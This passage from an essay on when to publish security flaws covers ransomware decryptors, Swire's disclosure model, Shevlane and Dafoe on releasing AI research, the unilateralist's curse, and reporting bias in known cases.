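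A private decryptor is like the camera. The gang sees that a victim has not paid, but not how the victim recovered the files, so it can attack hundreds of times and learn very little. Swire's model explains why secrecy works better for flaws in ransomware than for flaws in the software defenders use. It also helps explain the dispute between Wosar and Botezatu. Swire concludes that disclosure does more good when many outsiders need protection and nobody can inform only the friendly ones. Botezatu thinks this describes ransomware victims, while Wosar believes private contacts reach enough of them.

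Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity criticised the model on a public mailing list. Aitel (2004) pointed out that people who look for flaws run a program on their own computers and can restart it as often as they like, so a hidden defence in it will never surprise them. Swire answered that some software runs only on other people's machines. Private testing can also miss problems when the test computer differs from the target. In the BlueKeep case, Dillon's test computer lacked the patch that probably caused the crashes.

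Adam Shostack's blog post *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) raises a more damaging objection, that the model depends on how much an attacker learns from each attempt, which is very hard to estimate. Defenders who underestimate this will expect a secret to last for weeks when it has only days left. Swire agreed in a comment that the estimate is often difficult. His model fits most of these cases once the outcome is known, but it would have been much less useful to Bitdefender in January 2021, because the company would have had to guess how soon DarkSide would notice its own mistake, which is the same unknown as p₀.

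### Is AI different from software?

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their 2020 paper after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages because it feared misuse. OpenAI borrowed the idea of staged release from computer security, and its critics used arguments from the same field to demand openness. Two master's students published their own copy of the model to show that withholding it was futile.

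Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that lessons from software apply to AI. A software company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many users receive it automatically. Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. Nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, and a program that detected fake voices might have to listen to everyone's calls. Attackers can also run the detector themselves and send only the fakes it misses. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

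Jailbreaks fit this conclusion only partly, because a company that runs its own model can protect all its users at once. People who have downloaded an open model are more like the owners of Blaze's office locks, and biological misuse is even harder to defend against. Whether an explanation helps the attacker depends on where defenders would have to make the change, and in AI research that change ranges from easy to nearly impossible.

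Software is also a less encouraging comparison than Shevlane and Dafoe suggest. The Slammer and WannaCry worms and the BlueKeep attacks all used flaws that Microsoft had already released patches for. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* looked for evidence that finding and fixing flaws leaves fewer for criminals to discover, but its data could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at the same rate for years. If they do, disclosure helps defenders less than its supporters claim. Defenders also have less time to patch now that AI helps attackers write exploits.

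Shevlane and Dafoe observe that different parts of a publication help different readers, which applies well beyond AI. A scientific insight helps capable people who could not quite have reached it themselves, while finished code helps people who could not have written it. Fogh's post was useful to a former Intel engineer, whereas anyone able to run Metasploit could use Dillon's exploit. A researcher who wants defenders to understand a failure can therefore avoid helping the least skilled attackers by describing the failure in words and withholding the code, though this will not stop an expert.

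### When several people hold the secret

These theories treat publication as one decision, but often several people know the same thing and any one of them can publish it, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of publishing, the chance that it stays secret is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 20 people, it falls to 12%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, compare cases where several people can each publish the same information to an auction in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. In their model, everyone wants what is best for the public but estimates the value of publishing with some random error. If publication is harmful by one standard deviation of that error, a single person would wrongly judge it beneficial about 16% of the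 time. With four people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%.

They propose that each holder become more cautious as the number of holders grows. If the true value of publishing varies about as much as the errors in estimating it, two holders should each publish only when the estimated benefit is above 0.54 standard deviations, and four holders only when it is above about 1. The holders could also vote, or each try to guess how a vote would go.

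Ransomware researchers would have trouble applying any of this, because those who keep a flaw secret also hide it from other researchers. Neither Bitdefender nor the Korean researchers knew that others had already found the same flaws, so they could not have called a vote or reliably estimated how many people knew about them. A police force or national cybersecurity agency could keep a confidential list of known flaws, so that researchers could check with it before announcing one. The list would be a tempting target, but it might have prevented both disputes.

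The model may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that people differ only in their honest estimates. A security company gets publicity from announcing a decryptor, so it has a reason to publish even when its estimate is close to zero.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history seems to count against their argument, because people now regard many unilateral acts as progress. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would probably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, makes this concession central to its case against the paper. The objection is persuasive when the people who know a secret have an interest in keeping the public ignorant, as Blaze's locksmiths arguably did. It is weaker for a flaw in ransomware, because nearly everyone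 who knows about the flaw is trying to help the same victims.

### Cases that leave no trace

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the ones that turned out badly. The record of published explanations has a similar problem, because a repair the next day makes a better news story than an explanation nobody used. Suppose researchers publish 100 explanations and attackers quickly use 10 of them to repair their attacks. If journalists write about 8 of those 10 and only 5 of the other 90, then 62% of the reported cases (8 of 13) end in a quick repair, although the true rate is 10%.

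The bias can also hide harm, because criminals and weapons programmes rarely say what they have read.

Known cases also understate how long researchers can keep a flaw secret. In a blog post that TechTarget quotes, Emsisoft said it would not name the dozen or so other ransomware families it could decrypt until their operators had found and fixed the flaws. Under that rule, a flaw that a gang never notices may never become public. Unit 221B described Zeppelin's weaknesses only after the gang had largely stopped attacking. If the gang had stayed active, outsiders might still not know that such a secret could last for more than two years.

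A prompt repair is not enough to show that attackers read a published explanation of the flaw. *Understanding Crypto-Ransomware* (2023) found that gangs usually corrected such flaws in the next version or family of programs, and inferred that they read security reports. Many probably do, but the gangs behind TeslaCrypt and BlackMatter corrected theirs before anyone had published an explanation.

Studies that start from a full list of cases avoid much of this bias. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws that researchers disclosed fully with attacks on flaws they disclosed to a limited audience. After full disclosure, attacks came sooner and reached more of the possible targets, but the total volume of attacks did not change. Attackers may have moved their effort from other flaws to the newly published ones.

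Nobody seems to have done the same for explanations of why attacks fail. Ransomware would be a good place to start, because the No More Ransom project keeps a public collection of decryptors. A researcher could compare how soon each gang fixed its program after a decryptor was released with how soon gangs fixed flaws that helpers had kept private. Companies such as Avast prefer to publish when a gang is no longer active, so the comparison would have to account for gangs that had already stopped making repairs.
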